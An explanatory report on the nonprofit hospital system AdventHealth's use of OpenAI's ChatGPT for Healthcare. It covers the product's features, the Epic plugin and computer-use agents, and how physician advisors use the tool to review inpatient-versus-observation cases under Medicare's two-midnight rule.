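# AdventHealth's Deployment of ChatGPT for Healthcare

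## What did AdventHealth and OpenAI announce?

AdventHealth is a nonprofit hospital system in the United States. Since January 2026 at the latest, it has given staff access to ChatGPT for Healthcare, the version of the ChatGPT chatbot that OpenAI sells to hospitals and clinics. Users include doctors and staff in IT, finance and human resources. When OpenAI launched the product on 8 January 2026, it named AdventHealth among the first customers. On 21 May it published a longer account of the deployment on its website, with a headline figure of an 80% cut in time spent on administrative tasks. Most of the public detail comes from OpenAI or from one AdventHealth executive it quotes.

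### The hospital system

AdventHealth was founded in 1973 and is based in Altamonte Springs, Florida. The faith-based organisation describes its mission as extending "the healing ministry of Christ". It has 57 hospitals in nine states, with the largest group in Florida and others as far away as Colorado and Wisconsin. Its more than 2,000 care sites also include doctors' practices, urgent care centres and hospices. It employs more than 105,000 people and takes in about $17.9 billion a year in operating revenue. In 2025 it served roughly 4 million patients.

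AdventHealth added AI to its imaging departments in 2020, well before it bought ChatGPT for Healthcare, to speed up stroke diagnosis, according to an article by Lindsay Cashio on the health system's website. Cashio also reports that AdventHealth turned down another AI tool because the data would have been stored overseas.

Rob Purinton became AdventHealth's first chief AI officer in January, evidently of 2025, after 20 years there. Around that time the system had more than 81 AI applications in use, according to WFTV's *AI chief dishes on integration for AdventHealth*. Some helped radiologists read images and decide which scans to look at first. Others summarised patients' histories for doctors or cut the number of clicks nurses had to make. In Becker's Hospital Review's *AdventHealth's AI chief aims to cut through the 'uncertainty' of AI*, an interview about his new job, Purinton said AdventHealth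 was mostly using the same kinds of tools as other health systems. He hoped to stand out by choosing better problems and fitting the tools into daily work more carefully. He called himself "a process guy", with a background in internal audit and quality management, and wanted AI systems that an auditor could check.

### Why hospitals buy a separate version

ChatGPT runs on a language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in response to a request. Hospitals have a lot of text they could give it, much of it in the electronic health record (EHR), the software that stores patients' charts and logs who did what and when. AdventHealth's EHR is made by Epic.

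OpenAI offers a business associate agreement (BAA) with ChatGPT for Healthcare, along with administrative controls and a search of medical sources. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the US federal law on how health care providers and their contractors handle patient information, requires a hospital to sign this contract with an outside vendor before the vendor may handle the hospital's protected health information (PHI). PHI is health information that someone could tie to an identifiable patient, such as a test result with a name on it. A nurse who puts a patient's notes into a personal chatbot account may be giving PHI to a company that has not signed a BAA.

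### From restricted chatbots to the January launch

In May, OpenAI (2026) reported in *AdventHealth advances whole-person care with OpenAI* that some AdventHealth employees had experimented with chatbots before they had an approved product, while formal policies restricted chatbot use. Purinton recalled that a few people were eager to start, while a very large number stayed "on the sidelines", unsure how the technology would help in their own jobs. OpenAI does not explain the restriction, but HIPAA alone would have been a sufficient reason for it.

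AdventHealth then bought ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's general product for large organisations, and later moved to ChatGPT for Healthcare. OpenAI gives no date for the first purchase, but it must have come before January 2026, because the healthcare version was already arriving by then. OpenAI also doesn't describe what staff did with ChatGPT Enterprise before the move, or say whether they could enter patient information into it. It presents the healthcare version as adding data protections and compliance support for regulated work.

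Purinton chose OpenAI for its models' reasoning ability, their structured output, and the controls over who could do what. He also liked being close to the newest technology and found the company collaborative. OpenAI does not say which other vendors, if any, AdventHealth considered. Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, sells a similar product, Claude for Healthcare, and its early users include the Phoenix-based system Banner Health.

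On 8 January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Introducing OpenAI for Healthcare* (OpenAI, 2026) that ChatGPT for Healthcare was available from that day and was "already rolling out" at eight organisations. Three were the large hospital systems AdventHealth, HCA Healthcare and Baylor Scott & White Health. The others were Cedars-Sinai, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and two children's hospitals, Boston Children's and Stanford Medicine Children's Health.

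The trade press repeated this at the time. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Healthcare* listed the same eight names and also said they were already rolling the product out. Axios' *ChatGPT unveils new health tool for doctors* (2026), citing a company spokesperson, said the rollout started on launch day. By either account, AdventHealth had begun by 8 January.

It is harder to tell how far the rollout had got. "Rolling out" could describe a few dozen accounts or many thousands, and a company launching a product has an incentive to name well-known customers in the first paragraph. John Brownstein of Boston Children's, one of several hospital executives OpenAI quoted at the launch, talked mostly about an earlier, custom-built tool. He described ChatGPT for Healthcare as offering "a path toward operational scale", which suggests that his hospital was near the beginning of its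 own rollout.

Purinton's January statement, which appears in AJMC's *OpenAI for Healthcare Aims to Streamline Clinical Workflows, Reduce Administrative Burden* (2026), confirms that AdventHealth was working with OpenAI but gives little further detail. He began with the benefits to "consumers" (the health system's word for patients), which were less friction and clearer, timelier information, and ended with time for care teams. By May, staff time was the main subject.

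AdventHealth's deployment uses ChatGPT for Healthcare, which an organisation buys and administers for its staff. OpenAI's product names are easy to confuse. ChatGPT for Healthcare belongs to a family called "OpenAI for Healthcare", which also includes a service for developers who build their own medical software on OpenAI's models. "ChatGPT Health", which OpenAI introduced one day earlier, on 7 January, is for members of the public with questions about their own health. "ChatGPT for Clinicians" is for individual professionals and dates from April, according to Fierce Healthcare's *ChatGPT for Healthcare unveils new integrations with Epic, public health data sources*.

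### The customer story of 21 May

OpenAI named AdventHealth as a customer on the day ChatGPT for Healthcare launched in January. Nineteen weeks later, in May, Becker's Hospital Review's *AdventHealth deploys ChatGPT for Healthcare* presented AdventHealth as "deploying the new ChatGPT for Healthcare" and listed nine things to know about the collaboration. It mentioned the January launch but not that OpenAI had named AdventHealth as a customer that day, so anyone who first heard about the deployment in May could easily have taken it for a new decision.

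By May, some AdventHealth staff had already been using the product for months, so the results on OpenAI's page could draw on more than first impressions or forecasts. An unknown number of staff had used ChatGPT Enterprise even earlier. Any comparison of work before and after ChatGPT depends on when the "before" period ends, which OpenAI does not specify.

OpenAI gave more detail in May than in January, when it had offered little more than AdventHealth's name and a general statement from Purinton. It described a particular use, in which doctors who review cases for payment purposes have the software summarise charts and draft their reasoning. It said that AdventHealth tracks how often people use the tool and that colleagues in the same field teach one another. It also published the 80% figure for the first time in this series of announcements. According to OpenAI, Purinton prefers to judge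 results by timestamps from the health record rather than by asking people how much time they think they have saved.

OpenAI says most of AdventHealth's measurable gains so far have come from doing existing tasks faster. It says AdventHealth now hopes to use AI in patient access, clinical decision support and new ways of delivering care. OpenAI reports no results for these plans.

The May page is best described as a customer story, an account of a client's experience that a vendor publishes on its own site, although Becker's Hospital Review called it a "news release". Vendors publish such pages to win more customers, and OpenAI ends this one by inviting readers to join the "more than 1 million businesses" that it counts as getting results from its products. The contents may still be true, since Purinton put his name to specific statements and an executive in his position would face consequences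 for inventing them. But OpenAI chose the client and the examples, and it quotes only Purinton. He is also the only source for the story of a doctor who stopped finishing his paperwork at home in the evenings.

Repetition can also make a claim look better supported than it is. The 80% figure appears in a results panel on OpenAI's page, without attribution to any AdventHealth employee. Becker's Hospital Review repeated it as something "the health system reports". A reader who found both might count one source as two.

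In a 2026 article for AdventHealth's website, Viktor Tuparov set out Purinton's five predictions for AI in health care that year. The article does not mention OpenAI or ChatGPT, but its themes closely match OpenAI's customer story. AdventHealth's early AI work had concentrated on documentation, chart review and administrative preparation, with the aim of giving time back to caregivers. Purinton also argued that AI succeeds only where an organisation has first fixed the underlying work process. The match suggests that the priorities in OpenAI's account are AdventHealth's own, although the article does not confirm the account's numbers or other particulars.

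### Developments since May

OpenAI mentioned AdventHealth again on 1 September, in *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026), which mainly announced a link between ChatGPT for Healthcare and Epic's health records. The link lets a clinician with permission ask what has changed in a patient's chart since the last visit. OpenAI listed AdventHealth as one of seven "healthcare launch partners", the same group as in January except for Stanford Medicine Children's Health, whose absence OpenAI did not explain.

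UCSF Health is the only organisation identified in the announcement as a pilot partner for the Epic connection, and its chief executive described his teams as still exploring and validating it. The announcement does not support the conclusion that AdventHealth's doctors now use the connection to query their patients' charts. Purinton discussed ChatGPT Work, which turns information into reports, analyses and presentations, and Codex, which writes and improves software. He spoke of putting these tools "in the hands of our team members", together with connected business data. This suggests that the deployment is spreading through office and technical work, whatever its use in patient care.

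The latest announcement came on 16 November, when OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026) introduced AI systems that operate software by clicking and typing, as a person would. One of OpenAI's examples is an MRI request, for which someone must now copy information from the medical record into an insurer's website. The partners OpenAI named were the insurer Cigna Healthcare, the pharmacy and insurance group CVS Health, and two health software companies, Abridge and Ambience. Pennic (2026) reported in *HLTH26* that on the same day OpenAI also added more than 20 connections to other companies' health care tools. AdventHealth has access to the new agents as a ChatGPT for Healthcare customer, but this doesn't show that it has switched them on.

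The version of ChatGPT for Healthcare that AdventHealth's staff tried in the winter was weaker and narrower than the one OpenAI now sells under the same name. OpenAI launched the product in January on its GPT-5.2 models, while the agents added in November run on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna.

### What the announcements leave out

OpenAI's announcements of January, May and September don't give the number of AdventHealth staff with accounts, which is their largest gap. The May page's only indication of size is the label "Enterprise". It describes the deployment in the present tense as reaching "across" the system, so the rollout was still going on. OpenAI's wording would be accurate whether 1% of AdventHealth's employees had access (about 1,000 people) or half did (more than 50,000).

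OpenAI does not give the contract's price or length either. Without the price, outsiders cannot compare the time saved with what AdventHealth pays. OpenAI names departments and job types but no hospitals. A patient at AdventHealth Ottawa, in Kansas, could not tell from the three announcements whether the doctors there have the tool.

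## What does ChatGPT for Healthcare do?

ChatGPT for Healthcare works much like ordinary ChatGPT. A user types a request, attaches a file if necessary, and gets text back. The research firm EMARKETER called the product "similar to basic ChatGPT" in *OpenAI accelerates its healthcare push with another AI launch*. The main differences are what the healthcare version can look up and how much control the hospital has over it.

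### The product as launched

The January version could search medical literature and cite what it found. OpenAI said the search drew on millions of peer-reviewed studies as well as public health guidance and clinical guidelines. In OpenAI's example, a neurologist asked about a patient whose thinking had declined after a stroke, and ChatGPT returned a table of possible diagnoses with a likelihood and sources for each.

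ChatGPT for Healthcare can connect to SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing and sharing an organisation's documents, and use the hospital's approved policies in its answers. This can help it answer questions that published research doesn't cover, such as whom a nurse should call at night or which form the hospital uses for a transfer. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare*, a help page for customers, the product can also connect to Microsoft's Teams and Outlook. Its answers can only be as current as the documents, so it may repeat an old policy that the hospital has left on SharePoint.

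Staff can also share templates, which are reusable instructions for common documents. OpenAI's examples were discharge summaries (the account of a hospital stay that goes to the patient's next doctor), patient instructions, clinical letters and support for prior authorization, the approval an insurer requires before it will pay for certain treatments. A template for a prior authorization letter might prompt staff for the diagnosis and the treatments the patient has already tried, then put them in the order the insurer expects. Once one person has worked out good instructions, colleagues only have to supply the details of the case. This probably matters a lot to people who write the same letter several times a day.

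Role-based access lets administrators set permissions by job instead of person by person, and they can give the medical search to everyone or only to groups such as clinicians. A cardiologist and a payroll clerk at AdventHealth could therefore have different tools. Staff sign in with their normal work account, and the hospital can add or remove users centrally as people join and leave. Audit logs record activity, which should suit Purinton, who wanted AI systems an auditor could check, although the logs don't show whether an answer was right.

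OpenAI bases the price of ChatGPT for Healthcare on that of ChatGPT Enterprise and adjusts it for the organisation's size and needs. The customer buys a pool of credits, which OpenAI says all users draw on when they use advanced features, with no cap per person. A health system may therefore need to buy more credits if it gets more staff to use those features.

### How a question becomes a cited answer

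OpenAI says the system automatically picks suitable sources for each question, but it has not published the internal steps. Products of this kind generally use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software first finds relevant text and the language model then writes an answer from it. For example, if a doctor asked whether a patient with severe kidney disease can take the usual dose of a blood thinner, such a product would look for text about dosing the drug in kidney disease and use it to write the answer.

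1. **Search.** The model turns the question into search terms, such as the drug's name, "dose" and "renal impairment". A search engine compares these with a large index of passages from papers and guidelines. It usually looks for similar meanings as well as identical words, so a question about "kidney disease" can find a guideline that only ever uses the word "renal".
2. **Selection.** The search may return hundreds of passages. A second program scores them for relevance and keeps a small number, perhaps ten or twenty. At this point a good system would put a current dosing guideline above an old report on three patients.
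3. **Drafting.** The software gives the model the doctor's question together with the selected passages, each with a label. The model writes an answer and puts the labels next to the statements they support.
4. **Linking.** The software turns each label into a citation. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, this shows the title, journal, authors and publication date, and the doctor can open the source.

Mistakes can occur at each stage. If the search misses the relevant guideline, the model can't use it. The model may also draw a sentence from its training instead of the retrieved passages, or cite a real paper for a claim the paper doesn't support. The citation makes such an error much quicker to find if someone opens the paper.

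EMARKETER pointed out that OpenAI did not specify at launch which sources the search covers. This matters to a hospital deciding whether to rely on the search, because "millions" of studies could still leave out the guideline a particular specialty uses most.

### How it differs from the other versions

Consumer ChatGPT is for individuals, and a hospital doesn't administer their accounts. In *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (23 July 2026), OpenAI announced that US users could connect their medical records and Apple Health data to ChatGPT. A patient might use this to understand a test result, while a doctor with ChatGPT for Healthcare would look at the hospital's record of the same test. Neither product gives either person access to the other's account.

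ChatGPT for Healthcare is similar to ChatGPT Enterprise, which AdventHealth used first. Both have role-based access, audit logs and a choice of where to store data. OpenAI singles out the medical search with citations as the addition. OpenAI can also set up ChatGPT Enterprise for work with patient data, and it offers the Epic connection to customers with that setup. AdventHealth's doctors gained a search tool when it changed products, but its finance staff may not have noticed much difference.

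ChatGPT for Clinicians is free to eligible clinicians in the United States. It has the cited medical search and, according to HIT Consultant, can track the continuing education credits that doctors earn by reviewing evidence. Eligible users can also get a BAA. They can't connect it to Epic, because a hospital has to approve and configure that link. A doctor at a health system without ChatGPT for Healthcare could get much of the same search for free, so the controls and connections are a large part of what a hospital pays for.

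### The Epic connection

The Epic connection that OpenAI released on 1 September is a plugin, an add-on that lets ChatGPT get information from another program. In some deployments, hospitals can also place ChatGPT inside the Epic screen, so doctors don't have to leave the chart.

According to OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*, the plugin can read clinical notes, medications, conditions, lab results and encounters (visits and hospital stays). It cannot change the record, order a test or message a patient. OpenAI describes it as "currently read-only", so a later version might be able to write to the record.

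Hospitals already restrict which charts each employee can open. The plugin keeps those limits by having users sign in with their own Epic accounts, so ChatGPT can obtain only what they could already see in Epic. The sign-in uses OAuth, a common standard that lets a person allow one program to fetch data from another without handing over a password. The hospital separately decides which roles may use the plugin, but this doesn't give anyone more access in Epic. Any flaws in the hospital's existing rules also remain, so a clerk who can open too many charts in Epic can now use ChatGPT to summarise them.

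The hospital's Epic team has to set up the connection before doctors can use it. The team requests OpenAI's app and enables it in a test environment, where selected users try it with invented records. The team then repeats the setup in the real system, and an administrator chooses who gets access.

A hypothetical 68-year-old woman with heart failure last saw her doctor in March. Since then, she has spent three days in hospital, a cardiologist has doubled her dose of diuretic (a drug that removes excess fluid), and a blood test has shown low potassium. At her September appointment, her doctor asks ChatGPT what has changed since March.

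Before the connection existed, the doctor or an assistant would have had to open her chart, look for everything added since the March visit, and paste or upload the March note, the hospital's discharge summary, the cardiologist's letter, the medication list and the lab results. ChatGPT could summarise those documents well, but if the doctor or assistant overlooked the blood test, it would not appear in the summary unless another document mentioned it.

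With the connection, the doctor enters the question and the patient's record number. ChatGPT gets the available encounters, notes, medications and results from Epic and compares those from before and after the March visit. The reply might list a hospital stay, a doubled diuretic dose and low potassium on the latest test, with references to the chart entries. The doctor can open and check those entries, then ask whether anyone has repeated the potassium test.

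| Step | Before the connection | With the connection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find the last visit and later records | Doctor or assistant searches the chart | ChatGPT fetches available records |
| Supply the text to ChatGPT | Doctor or assistant pastes or uploads it | No pasting for records the plugin can reach |
| Write the summary | ChatGPT | ChatGPT |
| Check the summary against the chart | Doctor | Doctor, with references to the chart |
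| Order another potassium test | Doctor, in Epic | Doctor, in Epic |

Most of the time saving should come from the first two rows. They also make a new kind of mistake possible, because the doctor may no longer know which documents ChatGPT had. OpenAI says the available information depends on how the hospital has configured Epic and which types of record it has approved. If ChatGPT finds no second potassium test, there may have been none, or the result may be somewhere the plugin can't reach.

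### Public data and other plugins

The other September addition, Healthcare Public Data, connects ChatGPT to nine official sources. OpenAI names five of them:

- PubMed, an index of medical research
- ClinicalTrials.gov, a register of trials
- DailyMed, which holds drug labels
- RxNorm, a standard set of drug names and codes
- CMS Coverage, which has Medicare's rules on what it will pay for

The medical search in the January product suits broad questions, such as how to treat a condition. The plugin is better for looking up a particular record or checking its version. For example, a pharmacist could find the latest warning on a drug label, and a research nurse could compare the entry criteria for several trials still recruiting. The coverage rules may be the most useful source for a hospital's payment staff, since using an old version of a policy can be worse than having no policy to consult.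 The plugin has no access to patients' charts.

*OpenAI Expands ChatGPT for Healthcare* (Pennic, 2026) lists 21 more plugins that OpenAI added on 16 November. They include UpToDate Expert AI, from a medical reference that many doctors use, and Amion, which hospitals use for on-call schedules. Others, such as Availity and Stedi, help health care providers and insurers exchange information. The range of plugins shows that OpenAI wants staff to use other software through ChatGPT. A hospital would still have to decide which of these companies it trusts and which of its employees need their plugins.

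OpenAI also improved the medical search in November. In *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*, it promised "stronger clinical answers" alongside the plugins and the new computer-use agents.

### Computer-use agents

A plugin works only with programs that have an interface other software can connect to. Many insurers' websites and older hospital systems don't have one, so staff copy information from one screen to the next. Computer-use agents can work through the same screens instead. The agent typically receives a screenshot, chooses where to click or what to type, and checks the result before acting again.

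For the MRI request mentioned earlier, an agent would open the patient's record and find the diagnosis, the doctor's reason for the scan and any earlier treatment. It would then go to the insurer's website and fill in the form. The hospital could have it stop there until an employee approved the request. OpenAI also lists referrals, discharge planning and contact with patients between visits as possible uses.

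Pennic describes an OpenAI test in which the agent handled messages in a simulated health record inbox. The agent reviewed notes about a child's broken bone and the child's recorded weight, then drafted ibuprofen dosing instructions and cast care advice. It left the message unsent and set the unsigned chart notes aside for a clinician. This was harder than copying an address into a form because the right dose depended on finding the right weight.

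The Epic plugin only lets ChatGPT read records, but an agent that can click and type could, in principle, enter text anywhere in a health record that its user account allows. A hospital would therefore need to set separate limits for agents. OpenAI says customers can configure approvals and control what the agents can access. Collab365's *GPT-6 Astra turns computer use into an admin decision* reports that the underlying computer-use ability was off by default for enterprise customers when OpenAI introduced it in September. Administrators could restrict which websites and desktop programs an agent used and require a person to confirm important actions.

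OpenAI made the agents available in ChatGPT for Healthcare immediately, but there is still little public evidence that hospitals use them in daily work. According to the headline of Landi (2026), CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge are collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents. Fortune (2026) called OpenAI's September video of computer use "seamless, albeit staged". Pop-up warnings and expired logins make a hospital's own screens harder for agents to use than those in a demonstration.

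### From GPT-5.2 to GPT-6

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, eight months after it launched ChatGPT for Healthcare on GPT-5.2 models. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* described the new model as the company's best for computer use and professional work. At first, the model was available in the API (the service for developers), Codex and ChatGPT Work.

It is less clear which model answers an ordinary question in ChatGPT for Healthcare. OpenAI's help page refers only to its "latest healthcare-optimized models", and Pennic links the GPT-6 models to the agents. Any result in the customer story of 21 May predates GPT-6, the Epic plugin and the agents. Staff may get better results on the same task today, but the May figures aren't evidence of that.

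### The main alternatives

The most similar competing product is Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare, which came out a few days after OpenAI's January launch. *AI Giants Vie for Healthcare Dollars* describes it as a set of tools mainly for finding medical reference information and speeding up paperwork. Microsoft's Dragon Copilot focuses on dictation and ambient scribing, in which software listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. It is separate from Copilot Health, the consumer service Microsoft announced in March.

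Epic may be the more serious competitor at AdventHealth, since its software already holds the patient charts. Its AI assistants are Emmie for patients, Art for clinicians, and Penny for billing and other administrative work. Epic says more than 85% of its customers use its AI (*Healthcare AI market heats up*, Becker's Hospital Review), although that could include a hospital that uses one small feature. Epic also sells Agent Factory, which lets health systems build agents without writing code. In August, Ochsner Health in Louisiana became the first to use an Epic tool that draws on patient records for outpatient visits (Hughes, 2026, *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool*). In October, Epic introduced Connectors, which let its agents get information and perform tasks in other companies' programs (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*).

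OpenAI is expanding into health records as Epic expands beyond them. Epic has the advantage for questions about a patient's chart because its software already holds the chart. ChatGPT has a stronger case for work that has little to do with charts, such as writing finance reports or software, and AdventHealth has bought it for those departments too. The health system may well use both.

### Which parts does AdventHealth use?

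The best-documented clinical use at AdventHealth is still the case review in the May customer story. Purinton mentioned ChatGPT Work, Codex and connected business data in September, but did not say how many people had them or which business systems AdventHealth had connected. It is also unclear whether AdventHealth's administrators have turned on the medical search for all clinicians or only some.

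As of early December 2026, no one appears to have publicly announced that AdventHealth has turned on the Epic connection. UCSF Health remains the named pilot. AdventHealth has the two main requirements, Epic and ChatGPT for Healthcare, and a hospital can finish the setup without announcing it, so AdventHealth may be testing the connection or even using it. But the chart summaries that OpenAI described in May can't be evidence of this, because they came more than three months before the connection was released.

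## How do AdventHealth's physician advisors use it?

AdventHealth's physician advisors use ChatGPT for Healthcare to prepare the argument that a patient's stay meets the rules for payment. Physician advisors are doctors the hospital employs to review such cases rather than treat the patients. OpenAI says a review often takes about ten minutes without AI. ChatGPT can summarise the chart, pick out relevant details and draft a written explanation of why the patient needed that level of care, but the doctor still makes the decision.

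The reviews are part of utilization management, in which a hospital checks whether a patient's care meets an insurer's or Medicare's criteria for payment.

### Inpatient or observation?

A patient can spend the night in a hospital without being an inpatient. If a doctor isn't yet sure that a patient needs admission, the hospital can keep them under observation, which counts as outpatient care. The patient may not notice the difference, since the bed, nurses and drugs can all be the same.

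Hospitals bill inpatient and observation stays differently. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people, pays for inpatient stays under Part A and outpatient care, including observation, under Part B. The payment for an inpatient stay depends on the patient's diagnoses, procedures and severity of illness, according to the *Fact Sheet* (2026) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. It is usually more than the hospital would get for the same stay under observation.

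Patients typically pay 20% of Medicare's rate for outpatient care, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare, Observation Care, and the Two-Midnight Rule*, whereas inpatients pay a fixed deductible. A short observation stay can therefore cost a patient less than an admission, and a long one can cost more. Days under observation also don't count toward the three inpatient days Medicare requires before it covers care in a skilled nursing facility, where many older patients recover after leaving hospital.

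Most of these cases depend on the two-midnight rule. Since October 2013, Medicare has generally paid for an inpatient stay if the doctor expected the patient to need hospital care across at least two midnights and the medical record supports that expectation. CMS adopted the rule because its auditors had found high error rates in inpatient billing and because more patients were spending long periods under observation instead of being admitted.

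The test is what the doctor could reasonably expect, so the hospital can still bill for an inpatient stay if the patient recovers unexpectedly and goes home after one night. Auditors should consider only what the doctor knew or should have known at the time, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors.

Some shorter stays qualify too. Medicare pays for some listed procedures only on an inpatient basis, although CMS is phasing out the list. It also makes an exception for patients who have just gone on a ventilator. Since 2016, other short stays have qualified case by case if the record supports the admitting doctor's judgement, and these are probably the most open to dispute. Medicare's regional claims contractors have audited samples of short stays since September 2025, when they took over the job from separate quality organisations.

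Private insurers also sell Medicare coverage, called Medicare Advantage. Since 2024 these plans have had to apply the two-midnight test, but they can dispute whether the doctor's expectation was reasonable. For patients with other private insurance, the criteria depend largely on the insurer and its contract with the hospital.

### From the nurse to the physician advisor

A nurse usually does the first review, comparing the chart with a commercial set of criteria. The two main sets are InterQual, owned by UnitedHealth Group's Optum, and MCG, owned by Hearst. For each condition, they list the symptoms, test results and treatments that justify a given level of care. A pneumonia checklist might include the patient's oxygen level and whether they need intravenous antibiotics. OpenAI doesn't say which set AdventHealth uses.

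If the case meets the criteria, the review normally ends there. Otherwise the nurse sends it to a physician advisor, who can consider factors the checklist leaves out. For example, a patient may narrowly miss every threshold but have several milder problems that together make it unsafe to go home.

The physician advisor makes a recommendation to the treating doctor. *Quality improvement project to reduce medicare 1-day write-offs* describes how one hospital handles Medicare inpatients who are about to leave before a second midnight. An alert in Epic prompts the treating doctor to speak to the nurse reviewer, who consults the utilization management team. If the team recommends observation and the treating doctor agrees, they cancel the discharge order and change the patient's status before the patient leaves. If doctors disagree, two members of the hospital's utilization committee may have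 to review the case, according to The Hospitalist's *What is the two-midnight rule, and why does it matter?*

An insurer may still refuse to pay for the inpatient stay. The hospital can then ask for a peer-to-peer call, in which the physician advisor or the treating doctor argues the case with a doctor who works for the insurer. A clear rationale helps on the call, because the physician advisor may have reviewed dozens of other patients in the meantime. If the call fails, the hospital can usually appeal formally.

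### A ten-minute review

The following case is invented. A 77-year-old woman with traditional Medicare and a history of heart failure comes to the emergency department at 8 p.m. on Monday with pneumonia. She gets oxygen and intravenous antibiotics, and the doctor keeps her under observation in case she can go home on Tuesday. At noon on Tuesday she is still too ill to go home, so the doctor admits her as an inpatient, expecting her to stay until at least Wednesday. The nurse reviewer finds that her oxygen level, 93% on a small amount of extra oxygen, narrowly misses the criteria. The case reaches the physician advisor at 2 p.m.

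Without ChatGPT, the physician advisor reads the doctors' notes, the nurses' records, the test results and the medication list. Most of this is routine. The important details are that the patient's oxygen level fell to 86% when a nurse tried turning off the oxygen at 11 a.m., and that her kidneys are working less well than on Monday.

The physician advisor then checks the criteria. The woman's first midnight counts towards the two even though she spent it under observation, according to a leaflet from Ensemble Health Partners, which manages billing for hospitals. She therefore needs a medical reason to stay for one more midnight. The failed attempt to stop the oxygen is a good one, but staying only because her family couldn't collect her until Wednesday wouldn't be.

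Finally, the physician advisor writes the rationale. It might read: "The patient has pneumonia and a history of heart failure. Oxygen saturation fell to 86% at 11:00 without supplemental oxygen. Kidney function has worsened since Monday. When the doctor wrote the inpatient order, the patient needed oxygen, intravenous antibiotics and monitoring past a second midnight."

With ChatGPT, the work would divide roughly like this:

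| Step | ChatGPT | Physician advisor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the chart | Writes a structured summary | Checks the summary against the chart |
| Find the relevant details | Picks out likely ones | Looks for omissions and decides what matters |
| Check the criteria | OpenAI doesn't say | Applies the two-midnight rule or the insurer's criteria |
| Draft the rationale | Writes a first draft | Corrects and approves it |
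| Recommend inpatient or observation | No role | Decides |
| Call the insurer's doctor after a denial | OpenAI doesn't say | Argues the case |

OpenAI counts checking criteria as part of the ten minutes of work but doesn't list it among the things ChatGPT does. A doctor could still ask ChatGPT to check them. The two-midnight rule is public and fairly short, so the doctor could include it in the request. InterQual and MCG are licensed products, so a hospital would have to find out whether its licence allows staff to enter them into an AI system.

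OpenAI also doesn't say how chart text reaches ChatGPT. The Epic connection wasn't available yet, so the doctors probably pasted or uploaded the text, or used a connection AdventHealth had built itself. The method affects speed, because a doctor who has to open every note to copy it has already done some of the reading. It also affects accuracy, because copying only the other doctors' notes may leave out the nurse's 11 a.m. entry.

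### Errors and who pays for them

If ChatGPT's summary left out the 86% reading, the physician advisor might decide that the woman could have gone home on Tuesday, and recommend observation. The hospital would get the lower payment, and she would owe a share of each outpatient service. If she stayed until Friday and then needed a skilled nursing facility, Medicare wouldn't cover it, because she would have no inpatient days. Some patients in this position have been able to appeal since 2025, but first they have to understand what happened. Medicare would spend less, so its auditors have little reason to look for this kind of mistake.

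ChatGPT might instead invent a finding, such as a second drop in oxygen on Tuesday afternoon. If that persuaded the physician advisor to support a weak case, Medicare could pay for an inpatient stay that the chart doesn't justify. If an auditor noticed, the hospital would have to return the money, although it could appeal or bill Medicare again under Part B, according to the Congressional Research Service.

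Many large employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire a private insurer to process them, so the employer bears the cost when the insurer wrongly approves a claim. Emerson (2026) reports in *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth* that six such employers are suing UnitedHealth over claims it allegedly approved improperly.

A rationale that ChatGPT has written to fit the criteria is harder to catch, because every fact in it may be true. Suppose the woman's oxygen level had been steady at 95% without extra oxygen by 1 p.m. A draft that mentioned only the 86% reading would be accurate but misleading. A doctor who asks for "a rationale for inpatient admission" is asking for one side of the argument, so it would be safer to also ask for the evidence against admission. The payer bears the cost if the one-sided rationale succeeds, but the hospital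 bears it if an auditor later rejects the rationale.

ChatGPT could also easily justify an order with results that came after it. If a physician advisor reviews a Tuesday order on Thursday, the chart also contains Wednesday's results. A rationale that cites a bad result from Wednesday would still read well, but an auditor should disregard that result because the admitting doctor didn't have it. Putting a time next to each finding, as in the invented rationale above, makes this mistake much easier to spot.

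### Tests of language models on similar work

*AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (Awan and Raza, 2026) tested three language models on writing requests for prior authorization, an insurer's advance approval of a treatment. Across a range of cases, the letters gave accurate diagnoses, argued well that the patient needed the treatment, and listed the treatments already tried. But they often lacked billing codes, a request for a specific authorization period, or an adequate follow-up plan. An insurer could reject such a letter even if its own doctors found the medical argument convincing. A hospital could prevent many of these omissions with a good template.

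*CHI-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on both sides of the process. An agent acting for the hospital has to document and submit requests, and one acting for the insurer has to judge them against a written medical policy, which involves 0 to 50 clinical criteria (9.2 on average). One stage simulates the peer-to-peer call, in which the agent must defend or revise the insurer's preliminary denial in conversation with the patient's doctor, who has contested it. This is a more realistic test of a payment dispute than writing a single letter.

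*Opportunities and risks of large language models in psychiatry* describes earlier research at the NYU Langone Health System in New York that used a language model to predict insurance denials and other outcomes from clinical notes. A hospital could use such predictions to send its physician advisors the cases most likely to end in a dispute.

None of these studies tests the job OpenAI describes at AdventHealth of helping a doctor decide and explain whether a hospital stay should count as inpatient. A direct test would have physician advisors review the same charts with and without ChatGPT, then compare their decisions with those of an independent panel.

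### The hospitals' case: insurers already automate denials

Hospitals say they need AI because insurers already use software to refuse payment. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million of nearly 50 million prior authorization requests in 2023, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Potter is a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices. Only about 12% of the denials led to an appeal, but more than 80% of those appeals succeeded, so appeals reversed roughly one denial in ten. People probably appeal their strongest cases, so the other denials may have been sounder on average, but they are unlikely to have all been correct. The figures don't show how many of the denials involved AI.

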